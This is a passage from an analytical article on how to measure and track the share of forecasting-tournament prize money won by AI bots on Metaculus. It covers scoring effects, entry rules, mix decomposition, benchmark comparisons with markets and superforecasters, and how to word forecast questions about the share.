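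In reality, five more strong bots would also raise the field's average and so lower everyone's peer score by about half a point per question. The field has more than 180 entrants, so this effect is small, and the bots' share would still be about 46%.

In a small contest, the change in peer scores can matter more than the extra prizes. The three forecasters who gave probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90% to an event that happened have peer scores of −34.7, +8.5 and +26.2. If the one at 90% is a bot and the prize pool is $1,000, the bot would win $905 and the person at 80% would win $95.

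Suppose the bot's maker enters an identical copy. The person is now competing against two forecasts of 90%, so their peer score drops from +8.5 to +1.7. Squaring the scores magnifies this drop, so the person's prize falls to $5 and the two bots win the other $995. If adding the copy had not changed the scores, the person would have won $50.

#### Weak bots can help strong ones

Weak bots can also increase the bots' share, even if they win nothing, because the points they lose go to the other entrants. In Q3 2024, the last-placed account finished with −13,601 points, which raised the average total of the other 54 accounts from zero to +252.

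Weak opponents affect Peer scores in much the same way that easy questions affect Baseline scores. They raise everyone else's total by a similar amount, which brings the leaders closer together in relative terms. Peer scores prevent easy questions, but not weak opponents, from changing the prizes.

The spring comparison would have been quite sensitive to the strength of the field. If stronger competition had lowered the score of everyone in the top 20 by 10 points on each question they answered, the bots' share among them would have fallen from 33% to 24%, even with the same forecasts. Adding many poor bots could raise the share.

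#### What the entry limits prevent

The one-bot limit prevents a user from entering copies of the same bot, and Metaculus's general rules disqualify people who enter any contest more than once. But different users can enter very similar bots. Metaculus provides a template and a video that explains how to set up a bot in half an hour, and several successful bot makers have published their code.

Entering a bot is also cheap because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google donate credits for bot makers to use their models. More generous credits could attract more bots and raise their share of the winnings in a mixed contest. Reporting the share of prize money per bot as well would help show whether the increase came from better bots or just from more of them.

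### What the money says about skill

Prize share measures success at the top of a contest much better than a count of accounts or forecasts does. In the spring comparison, 173 of the 183 entrants (95%) were bots, but the ten best bots would have won 33% of the top 20's prize money. Bots with negative totals would have won nothing, however many forecasts they made.

Prizes also give people a reason to enter their best system and keep it running. On an unpaid leaderboard, a company might enter an early version to test it, or stop maintaining a bot after a few weeks. But some bot makers in the Cup have put a lot of work into their entries even though they can't win money, so people may still make an effort when the prize is low.

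The money can also encourage forecasters to take risks. In a post about incentive problems in forecasting tournaments, Sempere explains that if only first place pays, someone may do best by forecasting a surprising outcome, because everyone else will already have forecast the likely one. His example is a contest with a question about Joe Biden's winning or losing margin in Georgia. A close race was the most likely result, but a more extreme forecast could have offered a better chance of coming first.

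Metaculus's rule is less extreme, but squaring still rewards some gambling. Suppose a cautious bot always finishes with a total of 500, which gives a take of 250,000. A riskier bot has an even chance of finishing with 200 or 700. Its average total is 450, but its average take is 265,000. If the field is large enough that one bot barely affects the sum of takes, the riskier bot will win more money on average despite forecasting less accurately.

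This problem is smaller in a tournament with 300 questions than in one with 35, because good and bad luck have more chances to cancel out. It also affects both people and bots, so it would bias the share only if one group took more risks than the other. That might happen if bot makers can test different strategies on thousands of past questions and people can't.

Prize share also excludes the cost of running a bot. A bot that costs $1.40 per question costs $420 to run on 300 questions, and only 14 accounts won more than that in Q3 2024. If that bot wins $100, it still raises the bots' prize share, but its maker loses money unless donated credits cover the difference.

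The biggest problem with using prize share to measure ability is that it depends on the bots' opponents. Ordinary contests attract a mix of experts and beginners instead of a field of Pros, and the best forecasters may not enter for a $100 prize. Bots making the same forecasts could win a third of the money against the Pros and most of it against a weaker group.

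## Following the share over time

The automated share depends on more than the bots' skill, so a series tracking it is only useful if its publisher measures the same thing every time. No platform seems to publish such a series regularly yet, although Metaculus has most of the data for one.

The publisher should make four choices in advance and keep to them: which quantity to count, which platforms to include, whether to count bots that can't collect prizes, and how to treat hybrids. If one of these has to change, the publisher can calculate the share both ways for one season. Suppose that with hybrids counted as people, the share was 30% last season and 36% this season, and that counting them as half automated raises this season's figure to 45%. The share grew by 6 points, and the other 9 come from the change in method. Readers should compare next season's figure with the 45%.

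Each share should also be published with the raw counts behind it. The bot tournament had 402 questions in the last quarter of 2024, according to Metaculus, and 327 in spring 2026. The number of bots almost quadrupled over that time, but because there were fewer questions, the maximum number of forecasts, at one per bot per question, grew only by a factor of 3.2. Readers need the counts of accounts and questions as well as the share to work this out. Ideally, they would also get the number of forecasts and the prize money, broken down by people, bots and known hybrids.

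Some changes in the share will be luck. To see how much luck matters in a contest, an organiser can draw its questions at random with repeats allowed, recalculate the machines' share of the prizes, and do this a thousand times. If most of the results fall between 25% and 41%, a rise from 30% to 34% could easily be luck.

### When a change in the mix looks like progress

Suppose a platform runs one contest with short-term questions and another with long-term ones. Bots win 40% of the prize money in the first and 10% in the second. If the prize pools are equal, bots win 25% overall. The next year, the platform shifts money between the contests so that the short-term one has four fifths of the total. Bots again win 40% and 10%, but their overall share rises to 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%).

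A formula can separate this effect from real changes within each contest:

change in overall share = sum of (average weight × change in bots' share) + sum of (average bots' share × change in weight)

Each contest's weight is its fraction of all prize money, and the averages are over the two years. The first sum is the change within contests, and the second is the change due to the shift in the mix of contests. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 40 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.3, or 9 points.

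If bots had also improved in the short-term contest, from 40% to 50%, the overall share would have risen to 42%:

| Contest | Weight | Bots' share | Within-contest part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 50% → 80% | 40% → 50% | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Long-term | 50% → 20% | 10% → 10% | 0 | −3 |
| Overall | | 25% → 42% | +6.5 | +10.5 |

So well over half of the 17-point rise came from moving money between contests. Using averages is a compromise, because the within-contest part would be 5 points with the first year's weights and 8 with the second year's.

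Bots' overall share can rise even if they do worse in both contests. If their shares had fallen to 38% and 8%, they would still have won 32% of the money overall.

A publisher who finds the formula too complicated can add a second series that always weights the two contests equally. In the table's example, that series would rise from 25% to 30%.

The split can miss changes in the mix of questions within a category. For example, if the short-term contest replaced half its election questions with questions about share prices, the effect would appear as a change within the contest. Finer categories would show the shift, but they contain fewer questions, so they are noisier. Prize money also can't be divided neatly among a contest's questions, because Metaculus squares each entrant's total score.

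### How accuracy varies with the time span

The 40% and 10% figures are invented. The evidence doesn't clearly support the assumption that bots are better at short-term questions. Compared with prediction markets, bots seem to do best long before the outcome.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark of 1,367 events. Every model gets the same news and market prices and makes forecasts at several points before an event resolves. Several leading models were more accurate than the market far in advance, but the market became more accurate than they were as the outcome got closer, because traders reacted faster to breaking news.

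*TimeSeek*, by Shastri, Mostafa and Lee, found the same pattern with ten models and 150 markets. It used a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the market's. Claude scored +0.167 just after the markets opened, so its error was about a sixth smaller than the market's. Just before they closed, every model scored below −0.7, which means its error was more than 70% larger than the market's. Market prices are usually close to 0 or 1 by then, so a small difference in error can produce a very low score. If the market's error is 0.010, a model with an error of 0.017 scores −0.7.

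An apparent effect of the time left on a question may come from how uncertain the question is. *The Copier Line* found that forecasters on ForecastBench did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and prices tend to move away from 50% as the outcome approaches. A publisher should therefore record both how uncertain each question was and how long it had left.

Comparisons with people are older and less consistent. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compares superforecasters with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time:

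| Time until the outcome | Forecasts | Claude's Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 112 | 0.163 | 0.121 |
| 90 days | 110 | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| 180 days | 169 | 0.110 | 0.082 |

Claude's disadvantage doesn't grow or shrink steadily with time. Both sides scored best at 180 days, probably because those questions were easier, so raw scores aren't comparable across time spans.

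There is hardly any evidence about how well AI forecasts events years away. Mantic's Yann Riviere told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over such periods, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly. Alexander notes that researchers and traders don't want to wait fifty years for their results or payouts.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) should eventually help with the shorter end of this gap. It lists forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, and readers can filter them by time span. The forecasts have different dates, though, so a fair comparison would need questions that everyone answered at about the same time.

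### Other causes of false trends

The simplest misleading trend occurs when people leave the platform. If people make 800 forecasts and bots make 200, the automated share is 20%. If half of the people leave and human forecasts fall to 400, the share rises to 33%, even though bots still make 200. The raw counts make this clear, because only the number of human forecasts changes.

Free model credits produce the opposite pattern, in which human activity stays flat and many new bots appear soon after a company starts donating credits. Most of these bots will probably use that company's models, and some will disappear when the credits run out. When Metaculus launched its bot series in 2024, it asked bot makers to estimate how many tokens they would need (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for). A platform that collects such estimates could publish the amount of donated credit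 next to the automated share.

When a new rule takes effect, such as one that makes bots eligible for prizes, the bots' share usually jumps that day, while scores barely change. The publisher can keep the seasons comparable by also calculating what bots would have won in earlier seasons under the new rule.

Bots can also win more by copying the crowd forecast if they can see it. Metaculus prevents this in its bot tournaments. Elsewhere, the publisher can look for bots whose forecasts move closer to the crowd's over time and that do much worse when the crowd forecast is hidden.

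A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. *The Copier Line* found that one anonymous entry on ForecastBench was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any two competent forecasters will nearly agree.

Some bots have gained points through a technicality. On numeric questions, Metaculus scores a probability distribution, which bots submit through the API and people draw on a screen. According to Metaculus, some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft delivered. This "porcupine distribution" raised their scores without better insight into the question. An advantage that exists only on questions with whole-number answers is a sign of this trick. Metaculus removes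 the advantage by converting such questions to a format with a fixed list of possible answers.

If the automated share becomes well known, someone may try to inflate it. For example, if 20 companies' bots make 50 forecasts each and people make 1,000, the share is 50%. If one of those companies wants to advertise the rise of AI and adds 4,000 low-effort forecasts, the share jumps to 83%. Excluding that company, it would be 49%. Publishing the share with and without the largest operator would make such manipulation obvious.

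#### Changes in the scoring

A series can move even if every forecast stays the same. ForecastBench's published index for the superforecasters fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024. *The Copier Line* traced the fall to the formula:

index = 100 × (1 − √(market's average error + forecaster's error relative to the market))

The superforecasters' relative error stayed at −0.0173. As more questions resolved, the market's average error rose from about 0.056 to 0.077, which lowered their index by 4.7 points. The same file had also switched from Brier scores to this index on March 4 without renaming its columns, so a plot of the whole file would have shown a large jump on that day.

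A good safeguard is to keep a few bots unchanged as a reference. Metaculus did not change its own bots during the spring 2026 season. If unchanged bots started winning more in a mixed contest, the cause would have to be the questions, the rules or the other entrants. If they started winning less, the cause would be harder to identify, because a model's knowledge also gets more out of date each year.

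### Writing a forecast question about the share

People could also forecast the automated share itself, but small gaps in a question's wording can make the question impossible to settle. One Kalshi market would resolve Yes if a certain Claude model was "the top-ranked AI model" on April 30, 2026. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded this market from a trading experiment because the rule didn't name a ranking, and rankings can disagree.

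Another weak solution is to rely on the question author's opinion, because traders then have to predict that opinion as well as the AI's performance. If there were no clear result by the deadline, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would resolve to its author's "subjective credence" that an existing AI could have done it.

Work done partly by people and partly by machines is also hard to classify. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether a contest question about an AI-created song would include songs that people wrote and an AI sang. The commenter's estimate was 80% if such songs counted and 5% if they didn't.

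The 2027 contest that Metaculus runs with Astral Codex Ten is a good subject for a question on the automated share, because people and bots can both win its prizes. This wording should leave little to argue about:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What percentage of the prize money in the 2027 ACX/Metaculus contest will bots win? |
| Last day to forecast | June 30, 2027 |
| Source | The contest's final leaderboard on Metaculus, as it appears at 12:00 UTC on March 31, 2028. The question's author will save a public copy. |
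| Calculation | Prizes of all accounts with a bot label ÷ prizes of all accounts × 100, rounded to one decimal place |
| Bots and hybrids | Only Metaculus's label at that time matters. An unlabelled account counts as human even if its owner used AI for every forecast. |
| Prizes | Only prizes for forecasting count. Prizes for comments don't. A prize that the winner declines or donates still counts as theirs. |
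| Missing prizes | If the leaderboard shows scores but no prizes, the author will apply the contest's published prize rule to all eligible accounts. |
| Delay | If the leaderboard isn't final on March 31, the first final version before July 1, 2028 will count. |
| Annulment | The question has no answer if the contest pays no forecasting prizes, if no final leaderboard appears in time, or if it doesn't label bots. |

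If the leaderboard showed $10,000 in prizes and labelled bots had won $1,830, the answer would be 18.3%. Before publishing the question, its author should ask two people to apply the rules to an old leaderboard, and revise the wording if their answers differ.

The result would cover only declared bots and this field. Forecasters on the question could also affect the answer by entering their own bots, although a single new bot would rarely change it much. Asking the same question about the 2028 contest would start a series.

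### What the existing questions will reveal

Most existing questions are about when AI will beat people. In July 2026, the 207 forecasters on Metaculus' question *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?* put the chance at 98%, up from 91% in November 2025.

This probability can be high even if AI isn't better than the Pros, because one win is enough. If there were ten more comparisons before 2030, and AI had an independent 30% chance of winning each one, it would have a 97% chance of winning at least once. A Yes will therefore show that some AI system outscored a team of Pros once, but not that it could do so regularly. A No would be more informative, because it would mean that AI had failed at every attempt. Neither answer will measure the share of forecasting done by bots.

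Two other Metaculus questions are about when AI will reach a given level of forecasting accuracy, not what share of forecasting will be automated. In January 2025, the median forecast on *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021) was August 2030. In July 2025, the median forecast for when an AI would be among the site's best forecasters was February 2028, but only 17 people had answered that question, which Metaculus (2024) hosts for a user community.

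Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a more detailed question that will show how close the best bot came to the top humans, instead of resolving Yes or No. *What percent of the top 5 human average score* divides the best bot's peer score in the 2026 ACX contest by the average of the top five humans. In May 2026, traders thought a result between 90% and 100% was most likely, at 29%, and gave the bot a 28% chance of exceeding the humans' average.

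Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) compares the best bot with the "top 5 participants" in the summer 2025 Cup, a phrase that doesn't specify human participants. Unless the detailed rules exclude bots, the best bot could be among those five and be compared partly with itself.

Even a carefully worded ratio does not reflect how the other bots scored. Suppose the top five humans have 2,000 points each, the best bot has 1,900, and nobody else has a positive score. The ratio is 95%, and the bot would win 15% of the prize money under Metaculus's rule. If ten bots had 1,900 points each, the ratio would still be 95%, but bots would win 64% of the money.
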